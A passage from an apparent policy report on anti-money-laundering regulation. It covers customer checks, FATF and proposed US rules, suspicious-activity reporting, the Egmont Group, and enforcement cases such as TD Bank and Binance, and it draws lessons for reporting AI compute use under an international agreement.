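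The imbalance between leniency and strictness depends on the customer. Suppose Calder brings the bank $3,000 a year in fees, and enhanced checks cost $2,000 a year. The bank estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that Calder is laundering money and that the authorities will blame the bank for it, at a total cost of $5 million. The expected loss from blame is $5,000 a year, so the account would lose $4,000 a year on average. The bank refuses it, although Calder is almost certainly honest. If Calder brought in $300,000 a year, the same bank would gladly keep the account and might not look very hard for reasons to close it. The argument therefore predicts excessive caution mainly toward small customers. With large, lucrative ones, the bank is tempted to be too lenient.

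Being strict may also be getting riskier for banks. The Trump administration has targeted unjustified account closures, and WilmerHale advises banks to be careful with the proposed questions about immigration status, because Congress, states or a later administration may demand to know what risk justified them. A bank would then be judged in hindsight for being too strict as well as for being too lax.

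The conclusion also links two responses that can occur separately. Banks gather more documents, and perhaps file more reports than anyone can use, because they fear examiners who count documents. De-risking, in which a bank drops whole classes of customers instead of managing the risk each one poses, comes from fear of a ruinous penalty over a single customer. A reform can reduce one fear without reducing the other.

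### FATF's changes of 2025

FATF tried to correct the imbalance in February 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 140 responses. About 1.4 billion people still had no bank account, according to FATF (2025), and it wanted governments and banks to use lighter checks with more confidence. It made several changes:

- Measures must now be "proportionate" to risk, where the old word was "commensurate". FATF defines a proportionate measure as one that matches the level of risk and reduces it effectively.
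- Countries must allow and encourage simplified checks where risk is lower.
- Supervisors must take into account what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, so that they do not push it into overcompliance.
- A customer whom the bank never meets in person counts as potentially higher risk only if the bank has not taken suitable precautions.

The change from "commensurate" to "proportionate" probably matters least, since banks can disagree about the meaning of either word. The duty on supervisors addresses the main problem directly, because supervisors are now supposed to notice when banks are too strict. It is less clear how they should do this. FATF followed up with guidance on financial inclusion in June 2025, but the guidance is non-binding and offers examples from different countries instead of a single model, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money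 laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025). *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance*, a critique by CGAP, an organization that promotes financial services for poor people, called for clearer guidance on this kind of supervisory review.

CGAP also objected that FATF had applied proportionality only where banks already had discretion. Some FATF standards remain fixed rules, such as Recommendation 16 on the information that must accompany a payment. FATF was then considering whether to require details such as dates of birth and town names, which some people cannot readily supply. If it did, banks could not use their judgment to make exceptions for those people.

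### The 2026 American proposals

The United States has approached the problem through enforcement. US law requires each bank to have a compliance program with written procedures, a responsible officer, staff training and independent tests. On April 10, 2026, FinCEN and three banking agencies proposed new rules for these programs. FinCEN (2026) said the purpose was to move banks away from a "check-the-box" exercise and toward focusing on the customers who pose the most risk.

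The proposal distinguishes between setting up a program and carrying it out. If a bank has failed to set up a reasonably designed program, the agencies could act against it as before. If it has set one up properly, they could take enforcement action or significant supervisory action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. FinCEN also says that examiners should not substitute their own judgment for a bank's reasonable conclusions about risk. The higher threshold would apply to banks but not to the ten other kinds of business under FinCEN's program rules, such as casinos and insurers. It would not affect criminal liability.

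Suppose again that Calder was laundering money and the community bank missed it. If the bank followed a sound, documented method and misjudged this one customer, the failure is isolated and the agencies would take no action. If its software had been skipping most foreign payments, the failure would probably count as significant. If the bank's own tests had shown that exporters paid from Iraq were high risk, but it kept treating them as low risk, its program was badly designed and the new threshold would not protect it. FinCEN gives examples much like these last two, and warns banks against "paper programs" that look complete but detect no money laundering.

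In the invented figures above, a tenfold cut in the chance of blame would reduce the expected loss from $5,000 to $500, making Calder's account only just worth keeping. The reform is supposed to work this way, but it relies on banks believing that examiners have changed. Banks would also still face some risk of being judged in hindsight, because examiners would still ask whether a bank "knows or should know" that shortages of staff or money were undermining its program, and what a bank should have known tends to look obvious later.

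FinCEN would also gain some control over the examiners. The banking agencies would have to give it 30 days' notice before taking a significant supervisory action, and consider its views. The Federal Reserve did not join the other agencies in April. On July 7 it published its own version, which would apply to 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). The Fed's version uses the same threshold but leaves out the consultation with FinCEN. If Calder's two banks had different regulators, FinCEN might review a planned action against one and have no formal say over an action against the other.

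The Fed's board approved its proposal by six votes to one, according to the law firm Davis Polk, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting. In *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026), Barr objected to a "new, undefined standard" for both supervisory criticisms and enforcement, and worried that the Fed might find it harder to establish whether banks were complying. His objection to the wording is reasonable. The Fed itself asked for comments on whether banks need clarification of "significant or systemic", as WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) notes. FinCEN's version explains the phrase as a failure to implement a program "in all material respects", but does not define those words either, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The agencies would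 give banks more room for honest error, but a bank still could not be sure whether a borderline failure counted as significant or systemic.

None of these rules appears to be final as of early December 2026. The comment period closed on June 9 for the April proposal and on September 7 for the Fed's, and Morrison Foerster still described both as proposals in late October. The November proposal on ownership checks is open for comment until January 19, 2027. According to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*, the program rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalizes it, so banks are unlikely to work under it before the end of 2027. K2, a consulting firm, expects the results to depend on both the rule's text and how supervisors apply it.

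### Choosing between a threshold and a judgment

Anyone writing such duties, for banks or another industry, has to decide where firms will apply a threshold and where they will use judgment. A threshold suits cases where the firm can measure what matters and customers cannot easily split it up or disguise it. Customers can easily do this with cash deposits, and a later section covers whether the same is true of computing power. Judgment suits cases where the warning signs vary and offenders adapt, provided the firm knows its customers better than the government does.

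Most systems use both fixed thresholds and judgment. The $10,000 report is automatic, but the bank decides for itself whether a $9,000 deposit looks unusual. The 25% threshold determines which owners a bank must identify, and the bank uses its own scoring to decide how closely to examine them. Where rule-writers leave a decision to a firm's judgment, they must also choose how supervisors will review it. They can direct supervisors to consider only what the firm knew at the time, and require them to object to needless strictness as well as leniency. If they do neither, the firm will probably replace its judgment with its own threshold, set low enough to be safe.

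## Suspicious-activity reports and the agencies that receive them

A suspicious-activity report is a confidential report that a firm must file when it suspects that a customer's activity is criminal. A threshold report, such as the US report on cash transactions above $10,000, requires no suspicion, and an examiner can check afterwards whether the bank filed it. It is harder to check whether a bank failed to report a suspicion, because that depends on what its staff noticed at the time.

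### From an alert to an investigator

Suppose Calder Pumps, the invented Houston exporter, receives the $400,000 from the electronics trader in Hong Kong, and the software alert leads an analyst to ask for the invoice. Many alerts are closed at this stage, but Calder's invoice lists more pumps than its workshop could recondition in a year, so the analyst passes the case to a senior colleague, who decides whether to file a suspicious-activity report.

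The FDIC, a bank regulator, requires a bank to file a report within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has no suspect yet. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. In the report, the bank names the parties and explains why it is suspicious. If the suspicious payments continue, the bank can file again after each 90-day period, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. The same guidance confirms that a bank need not document a decision not to file. FinCEN had earlier encouraged banks to document these decisions, which gave them a reason to file in doubtful cases, since they would have had to write something either way.

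The report on Calder goes to FinCEN, which adds it to a database that 464 agencies can search. Nobody may ever look at it, but a tax investigator already looking into Calder's owner might find it a year later, or FinCEN's analysts might use it as one of thousands that show a pattern. Morrison Foerster reported that in September 2026 the analysts used 33,904 filings to identify about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to online investment scams.

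### Secrecy, and protection for the bank

US law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. Lawyers call such a disclosure tipping off. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four other regulators signed, gives three reasons for the ban. A warned suspect could frustrate an investigation, banks might become reluctant to report, and the people who file reports could be in danger.

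The ban covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying facts. The bank may ask Calder where the money came from, or tell Calder that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. It may also discuss the date, amount and parties of the payment with another bank. It may not mention the report, even if Calder could easily guess that it exists. Because nobody will confirm that there is a report, an innocent customer has no way to correct it.

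FATF's Recommendation 21 asks governments to protect firms and their staff from liability for reports they make in good faith, even if no crime took place. Without that protection, a customer could sue the bank for breach of confidence. But the protection also encourages banks to report, since a mistaken report has few consequences for them.

### How many reports there are, and how many anyone uses

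US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

FinCEN does not publish the share of suspicious-activity reports that investigators use, only how many investigations have some connection to a report. For instance, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found at least one filing on the main subject in 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, but those filings include routine cash reports. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing, and about nine-tenths of those began with a suspicious-activity report.

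By the FBI's count, subjects of five of its programs, which cover crimes from complex fraud to international terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2025, roughly 0.4% of the year's filings. Investigators could be using a much larger share, since hundreds of other agencies also search the database. But a matching name doesn't prove that an agent learned anything from the report. Of about 1,400 users who answered a FinCEN survey, 90% said the data helped them find new leads, though FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the value of the results.

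The IRS figures suggest that investigators more often search banks' reports for information about people they already suspect than use the reports to find new suspects.

### Why a higher fine can make reports less informative

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), by the economist Előd Takáts, models the reporting duty with one bank, one government and one transaction. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, and if it does, it receives a private signal, high or low, of whether the transaction is laundering. The signal is usually right but never certain. The bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short form, so the government sees only whether a report has arrived, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an honest customer. Bob Dole, the former US presidential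 candidate, is a real example of an honest customer who was reported.

Suppose, for example, that 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will be high for 90 of the 100 criminal transactions and for 90 of the 900 honest ones. If the bank reports only those with a high signal, it files 180 reports, and half of them are correct. If the government investigates each transaction with a probability equal to the chance that it is laundering, it will investigate about 90 of the 180 reported transactions and 10 of the 820 others, and catch about 45 cases of laundering.

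If the bank reports everything, each report has only a 10% chance of being correct. The government still carries out 100 investigations but catches 10 cases, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Investigations | Laundering caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| High signals only | 180 | 100 | 45 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

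Whether the bank reports low-signal transactions depends on the size of the fine. Such a transaction still has a 10-in-820 chance of being laundering, and if the bank does not report it, the government has the same chance of investigating it. Multiplying the two gives the bank about a 1-in-6,700 chance of being fined for not reporting. If a report costs $100 to write, the bank will start reporting low-signal transactions once the fine exceeds about $670,000.

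A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, monitoring everything and reporting the high signals costs the bank an average of $28 per transaction. The fine must be at least about $25,500 to make that worthwhile. If the fine is between $25,500 and $670,000, the bank monitors its customers and sends useful reports.

Takáts's most direct remedy is to lower fines that are above the upper limit. Supervisors could also promise a period without fines to banks that report well. A less obvious proposal is to charge banks a fee for each report, so that they bear some of the cost that a needless report imposes on its readers. In the example, a $100 fee would double the upper limit to about $1.34 million. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behavior rather than raise revenue.

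Cheaper filing has the opposite effect. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $1, no fine would produce selective reports, because the bank would report everything at any fine above about $6,700 but would not monitor at all until the fine reached about $9,300.

The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes more intensively, so a bank that doesn't report them is already more likely to be caught. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States increased both investigations and fines.

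Takáts found US data consistent with the model. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the yearly increase in banks' reports was more than twice as large in 2001–2004 as in 1997–2000. Yet federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. This evidence is suggestive at best, because investigators may have moved to terrorism cases after 2001, and the prosecution count excludes cases in which a report helped convict someone of a more serious crime than laundering.

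Later evidence from Italy is more favorable to enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after an on-site inspection than before it, especially if the authorities followed the inspection with an intervention. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This finding and Takáts's can both be right, because an inspection is a much milder threat than a ruinous fine, and Italian banks may still have been in the range where, in Takáts's terms, more pressure helps.

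The model's main weakness is that it covers only reports used as tips. When a government uses reports to choose whom to investigate, each needless one makes the choice harder. But US agencies mostly seem to search the reports for names they already have, and even a million irrelevant reports do little harm then, except to the privacy of the people in them. The crying-wolf problem should be worst where officials need the report to learn that a crime exists.

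### Financial intelligence units

FATF's standards call for every country to have a financial intelligence unit, but governments have set these units up in different ways. An administrative unit, such as FinCEN or Belgium's CFI, acts as an intermediary between the banks and the police. Banks may confide more readily in an agency that cannot arrest their customers. A law-enforcement unit, such as Britain's, belongs to a police agency and can act on a report more quickly. A judicial unit, such as Luxembourg's, works under prosecutors.

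Of the 139 units that answered a survey reported in the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), 102 were administrative, 18 belonged to law enforcement, two were judicial and 17 were hybrids. Many had powers beyond analysis; 97 could suspend a transaction and 58 could freeze assets.

Egmont's members received about 22.6 million suspicious-activity reports in 2024, along with 305 million cash reports and 852 million other threshold reports. Each unit keeps the reports from its own country. If FinCEN wants to know what Hong Kong's banks have reported about the electronics trader, it has to ask Hong Kong's unit.

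### The Egmont Group

Financial intelligence units request information from one another through the Egmont Group. The group began as an informal forum at a meeting on June 9, 1995, and is named after the Brussels palace where the meeting was held. It had 186 members by July 2026, according to its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026). Members send requests and answers over its encrypted network, the Egmont Secure Web. The group has no central database of suspicious-activity reports, and its secretariat doesn't analyze them.

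The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) set binding rules for these exchanges. FinCEN would have to explain the case, its link to Hong Kong and, as far as possible, how it intends to use the answer. Hong Kong's unit should send at least an interim reply within 30 business days. It may refuse if FinCEN cannot keep the information safe or has repeatedly failed to cooperate in return, but not on the grounds of bank secrecy or because the case involves taxes.

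FinCEN could use the answer only for the purpose it had given. It would need Hong Kong's consent to pass the answer to the FBI, though it could assume consent if it had named the FBI in its request and Hong Kong had not explicitly refused. If other US agencies can search FinCEN's files directly, FinCEN has to store the answer so that they see only what Hong Kong has agreed to let them see.

Egmont Group members sent one another 22,625 requests for information in 2024, about one for every thousand suspicious-activity reports they received. They also volunteered information to foreign authorities 106,736 times. The group's next strategic plan could require more systematic exchange, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*.

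Egmont's strongest sanction is exclusion. The heads of the units can suspend or expel a member. Under the charter revised in November 2025, the chair can cut off a unit before the heads vote if it threatens the network's security (Egmont Group, 2025). The heads normally decide by consensus, but the chair can overrule a lone objector whose concerns the group has already addressed.

Most known cases involve leaks or political interference. Egmont suspended Nigeria's unit in 2017 for failing to keep other units' information confidential and for lacking independence from its government, according to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*. It suspended El Salvador's in 2018, also over independence, and later readmitted both. In September 2024 it cut off Colombia's access to the network (Egmont Group, 2024) after President Gustavo Petro shared confidential information that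 Colombian officials had obtained through it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombian access*.

The Egmont Group (2023) suspended Russia's financial intelligence unit in October 2023, saying that the unit's position on its government's actions had eroded trust. Egmont had already barred the unit from leadership posts and from attending meetings in person, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Statement from Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Brian Nelson* (2023). The unit replied that the suspension was political and had no legal basis, according to the news agency TASS. Investigators in Russia and other member countries lost a channel for requests about each other's criminals.

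### What an AI reporting hub would receive

An international AI agreement could use both kinds of report. Threshold reports would suit any numerical limit in the agreement. A cloud company might report every customer whose compute use passed a tenth of the cap on training runs, and a chipmaker might report every sale above a certain number of chips. Suspicion reports would cover other warning signs, such as a customer that will not name its owner, or several accounts that seem to be working on one job, though a cloud company may not be able to observe all of this. *From Compute to Coercion*, a legal paper on AI-enabled operations between states, suggests that governments could require compute providers to identify customers, preserve records and report "defined high-risk activity".

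Takáts's model gives a reason not to rely heavily on suspicion reports in an AI agreement. Cloud companies could automate the reports at almost no cost. Legislators would be tempted to threaten enormous fines, because a forbidden AI system might do enormous harm. Officials would need the reports as tips, because they might have no other sign of a secret training run. In Takáts's model, reports become useless under these conditions. One remedy would be to require a named engineer to sign a reasoned explanation with every report, so that the engineer's time would work like a reporting fee.

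Reporting would also have to be faster, because a developer could finish a large part of a training run within the 30 days that a US bank has to file. An AI unit would need something closer to the rule on reporting urgent cases by telephone, and a power to suspend training runs like the power that 97 financial intelligence units have to suspend transactions. It would sometimes do better to let a run continue while investigators gather evidence, because stopping it would alert the customer.

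Some governments already have offices that receive confidential reports about AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These offices could be a starting point for national AI units, although the reporting duties are not deputization, because the developers report on their own systems.

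### Which national unit, and what it could share

Suppose an American cloud company rents out chips in a Malaysian data center to a company in Singapore. A bank branch reports to the financial intelligence unit of the country where it operates, so the cloud company would likewise report to Malaysia. Malaysia can inspect the building, but Singapore has the customer's company records, and the United States has the most influence over the cloud company. A workable rule might require the company to report to Malaysia, and Malaysia to forward copies to the other two countries. EU law already requires a financial intelligence unit to forward reports that concern another member state.

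Exchanging information on request, Egmont's main method, would miss one important kind of violation. Suppose the agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer splits a larger run between two countries, using 6 × 10²⁵ in each. Neither cloud company sees a breach, so neither national unit has a reason to ask the other about it. The units would have to compare their records routinely. Financial intelligence units in the EU have software for comparing scrambled lists of names, so that a unit can learn that another has a file on the same person without seeing the rest of its list. AI units could compare customers in the same way and add up the computing power used by any customer on both lists, provided that threshold reports began well below the cap.

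Cloud companies could also warn one another. US law lets financial institutions share information about suspected laundering if they register first, and more than 7,200 have registered. But only about 65,000 of the 4.8 million reports in 2025 mentioned such sharing. Sharing would be more sensitive among cloud companies, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent compute to AI developers while building models of their own. If one of them learned that a rival had just doubled its use of compute, it could guess that a new model was coming. Cloud companies might safely tell one another that a customer had failed an identity check, or that its accounts seemed to be running parts of the same job. They should send usage totals only to the national unit. Customers would not need to hand over code, data or model designs at this stage.

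Governments also have secrets to protect. Some would exempt their military projects from reporting. Others would fear, reasonably if the receiving unit is not independent, that a rival's intelligence service could use the reports to map their AI industry. Egmont's rules let a unit refuse onward sharing that would be "clearly disproportionate" to the legitimate interests of its state. This exception is tolerable for money laundering because few governments want to protect drug traffickers. But the AI customer who exceeds the cap may be a country's most valuable company, and its government could use the exception to hide the violation.

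Exclusion would also be a weak sanction. If the members of an AI network suspended China or the United States, they would stop receiving reports about much of the compute that the agreement was supposed to limit.

### Sending reports directly to an international body

The alternative is a hub that receives reports directly from the firms. Its staff could add up a customer's use across countries without waiting for any government to ask, and would notice the split training run as soon as the two reports arrived. Nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, provide a precedent. Operators of civil nuclear plants in the EU report their stocks of material directly to the European Commission.

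A government could still forbid its companies to report to the hub, but it would have to do so openly or hope that nobody noticed the missing reports. A national unit, by contrast, can withhold a report without anyone abroad knowing that it exists.

A direct hub would also have drawbacks. A leak from it could expose every large AI developer at once, whereas the leak in Colombia exposed information from one other Egmont member. The hub would lack the police, tax and company records that national units use to interpret reports. It could not search a data center unless the agreement gave it that power, so it would usually have to ask national authorities to act. Firms would also need legal protection in their own countries before they could safely send customers' secrets abroad.

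A mixed design seems more workable than either pure form. Firms would send threshold reports to both the hub and the national unit, giving only the customer's identity, the amount of compute and the location. They would send suspicion reports, which contain more sensitive detail, only to the national unit. The hub would add up the totals and ask national units to explain any that came close to the cap. This would limit what a leak could expose and what a government could hide. The number of reports should be manageable, because very few customers use compute on that scale, whereas about 335,000 firms and other filers send reports to FinCEN. But governments would have to let foreign officials see the size of their countries' largest training runs, and no Egmont member has had to give an international body a comparable view of its banks' customers.

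## Fines, monitors and personal liability for banks that fail

A bank that skimps on its checks saves money every year, and the government may take a decade to act. When the government does act, it can choose among several measures and often combines them.

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty | A regulator makes the bank pay, without a criminal conviction |
| Criminal plea | The bank admits a crime in court, pays a fine and often forfeits money tied to the crime |
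| Deferred prosecution | Prosecutors file charges but drop them after some years if the bank keeps its promises |
| Asset cap | A regulator forbids the bank to grow beyond a set size |
| Loss of license | The bank has to stop doing business |
| Independent monitor | An outside expert, paid by the bank, checks its repairs and reports to the government |
| Personal sanction | A regulator or court fines an individual or bars them from the industry, or a court sends them to prison |

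### TD Bank, 2024

In October 2024, TD Bank became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It is the tenth-largest bank in the United States and belongs to Toronto-Dominion Bank of Canada.

Banks' monitoring software uses rules, called scenarios, to flag payments that fit a suspicious pattern. TD made no substantive change to its scenarios from 2014 to 2022 and left whole types of payment out of the system, including domestic automated transfers and most checks. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a copy of the Justice Department's announcement, 92% of the bank's transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Most of it was surely wages, rent and bills. The three laundering networks that prosecutors identified moved about $670 million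 through the bank, or one dollar for every 27,000 that went unmonitored, though nobody yet knows what else the bank missed.

The bank's reason was cost. Executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to rise from year to year. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that TD had knowingly spent "an order of magnitude less" than its peers on anti-laundering work. The two executives in charge of that work listed staying within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review. When a senior executive worried the next year that the program lacked resources, its global head replied in part that he would look for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

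In the largest of the three networks, Da Ying Sze simply carried cash into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and deposited it in accounts that other people had opened. He gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. The bank filed the automatic reports on large cash transactions, but more than 500 of them did not name Sze as the person handing over the money, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which TD admitted. Internal reports listed a clothing company connected with him as one of the bank's top cash customers, even during the pandemic. The bank's compliance officer responded only by asking for the report quarterly instead of monthly. A manager wrote "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" in an email to a colleague about one of the laundering schemes, Fortune (2024) reported.

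In the second scheme, five branch employees helped launderers open accounts and issued them dozens of ATM cards, which the launderers used to withdraw about $39 million in Colombia. In the third, a supposed jewelry business moved nearly $120 million through shell companies before TD filed a report, and police had already alerted the bank by then. TD was also sometimes slow to act on bad customers its own staff had spotted. Customers whose accounts it was preparing to close received more than $5 billion between 2018 and 2021. Until mid-2019, a single employee reviewed the requests to close retail accounts.

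Four agencies imposed penalties on TD: the Justice Department took $1.89 billion in fines and forfeiture; FinCEN, $1.3 billion; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, $450 million; and the Federal Reserve, $123.5 million. These add up to $3.76 billion, but the agencies credited some payments against others (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), so TD paid about $3.09 billion.

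The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) also caps the combined assets of TD's two US banks at their level on September 30, 2024, which TD Bank Group (2024) put at $434 billion. If TD misses its deadline for repairs, the OCC can make it cut those assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. TD also needs the OCC's consent to open a branch, and before paying a dividend, its directors must certify that the repairs have enough money.

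TD had to accept two monitorships, a three-year one for the Justice Department and a four-year one for FinCEN. FinCEN chose its monitor from candidates the bank proposed. To protect the monitor's independence, TD may not hire the monitor's firm for two years after the monitorship ends. A separate consultant is searching payments back to 2018 for ones that TD should have reported. The results are due by April 2027, so some reports will reach investigators nine years late.

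TD spent $561 million on its US remediation in 2026, expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027 and plans to finish management's part of the work that year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). The asset cap lasts until the OCC ends the whole order, although the OCC can suspend it temporarily. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) nonetheless reports fast-growing US profits and plans for 100 new American branches.

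### HSBC and Binance

HSBC avoided a conviction. In December 2012 it admitted that it had failed to monitor its Mexican business properly and that drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the bank. It paid $1.92 billion, and prosecutors deferred the charges for five years while a monitor examined the bank, then dropped them in December 2017.

It is hard to tell how well the monitor did, because an appeals court ruled in 2017 that his report could stay secret. Leaked bank reports that journalists published in 2020 are a bad sign, because they showed that HSBC had moved money for a Ponzi scheme during the monitorship. Britain also fined HSBC $85 million, as Huang describes, for faulty transaction monitoring between 2010 and 2018, a period that includes the whole monitorship. That fine concerned a different part of the group, but the monitor's mandate covered HSBC's operations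 worldwide.

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. This included a $3.4 billion penalty from FinCEN, according to Willkie's *FinCEN sets the bar higher again* (2026). Binance had served American customers for years without filing any suspicious-activity reports. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, was also charged, unlike HSBC's executives. He pleaded guilty, resigned, paid $50 million and served four months in prison in 2024.

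In May 2025, the Justice Department told prosecutors to impose monitors only where the benefits justified the cost. By September, it had ended some existing monitorships, and Bloomberg reported that it was close to a deal with Binance to end the company's three-year monitorship early. FinCEN had imposed a separate five-year monitor on Binance. President Trump pardoned Zhao, Binance's founder, in October. A firm that expects such leniency has less reason to fear a long monitorship or a prison term for its founder, even if the fine stands.

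### The arithmetic of deterrence

Economists usually treat the decision to skimp as a gamble. If a bank saves an amount S by neglecting its checks, and has a chance p of suffering a loss F as a result, the threat deters it when

p × F > S.

This example uses TD's $3.09 billion as F. Nobody has published what the bank saved. Its later spending on repairs gives a rough idea, but that included a backlog of work that a sound program would not have needed, so the yearly saving was probably below $350 million. The table shows three possible yearly savings over ten years, about the length of the violations that TD admitted. The last column accounts for delay, since a fine paid ten years later is cheaper to a bank that can invest the savings meanwhile, here at 5% a year.

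| Saved each year | Saved in ten years | Chance of penalty needed to deter | Chance needed, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1.0 billion | 32% | 41% |
| $200 million | $2.0 billion | 65% | 81% |
| $350 million | $3.5 billion | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |

If TD was saving $200 million a year, the largest penalty ever imposed on an American bank for such failures would have deterred it only if it believed it was more likely than not to be punished.

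Other losses lower the required chance. In 2023 TD's US banks earned about $2.3 billion on $367 billion of assets. If the asset cap prevented growth of 5% a year for three years, and the lost business would have been equally profitable, the cap would cost TD about $840 million. That would lower the required chance in the second row from 65% to 51%, before any allowance for delay. TD's strong US profits suggest this overstates the damage, since a capped bank can sell its least profitable assets and lend the money elsewhere. But TD had also abandoned a $13.4 billion takeover of First Horizon, an American bank, in 2023 after failing to get a date for regulatory approval. Much of the repair bill should not count as a penalty, because TD should have been spending that money all along.

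The formula also treats the bank as a single decision-maker, but the managers who benefit from keeping costs down may not be the people who pay the fine. At TD, managers who kept costs flat in 2016 could list that as an achievement the same year, and shareholders paid the fine in 2024.

### Repeat offenders and concealment

UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage arm, paid $14.5 million in 2018 for failures that included poor monitoring of foreign-currency transfers. It told FinCEN that a new system would fix the problem by mid-2019. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the firm did not switch the system on until March 2021, and had tested it so badly that gaps remained until 2023. In the meantime, employees copied data for some accounts by hand from four systems into a spreadsheet, at most once a quarter. An executive insisted on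 monthly checks, but the firm never introduced them. It failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 transfers worth over $10.5 billion, and did not tell FinCEN that it had missed its deadline.

In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty, its largest on a broker-dealer. Of this, $48 million went to three other regulators and $62 million to the Treasury. FinCEN may waive the remaining $15 million if the firm spends that much on an outside review and the resulting improvements.

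The whole penalty is less than one day's revenue for the UBS group, which took in $49.6 billion in 2025. But deterrence depends more on how the penalty compares with the savings, and postponing a software project for two years probably saved UBS far less than $125 million. The order describes something closer to a botched project than a profitable gamble. If so, a heavier fine in 2018 might have drawn more attention from senior managers, but regular testing by someone outside the firm would probably have found the gaps sooner.

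New York's financial regulator began asking Swedbank, a Swedish bank, about its customers after the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from the law firm Mossack Fonseca. In July 2026 Swedbank agreed to pay $50 million for withholding critical information from the regulator about its relationships with Mossack Fonseca and related parties. Morrison Foerster points out that the penalty was for this lack of candor, not for the underlying anti-laundering failures. Hiding evidence lowers p in the formula, so if concealment carries no penalty of its own, a bank can easily use it to weaken every other penalty.

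Both cases fit the American shift toward punishing willful misconduct and repeat offenders. In civil cases under the US anti-laundering law, "willful" includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so FinCEN does not have to prove that anyone knew the bank was breaking the law. TD's decision to leave known gaps open would qualify as willful. But a bank whose managers avoid learning much about its weaknesses may be less likely to be punished, so how well the policy works depends on how readily regulators treat ignorance as reckless.

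### Banks too important to close

F excludes any loss above what a government is willing to impose. In 2012 officials worried that a criminal conviction could lead to HSBC losing its US license and destabilize the financial system. Britain's finance minister raised such concerns with his American counterparts. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute.

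The same difficulty arose with TD. Under a 1992 law, the OCC must begin proceedings to decide whether to revoke a national bank's charter if the bank is convicted under the main money-laundering statute. TD's bank instead pleaded guilty under the general conspiracy statute, which does not trigger that duty. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Justice Department of arranging the plea to protect the bank. The department could answer that closing the bank would have punished more than 10 million customers for what its managers did.

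An asset cap is a more believable threat, because a regulator can impose it without endangering depositors and tighten it gradually. Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, said in 2023 that his agency would consider limiting the growth of banks that did not fix known problems, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*. The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's assets for more than seven years after the bank opened accounts without customers' permission.

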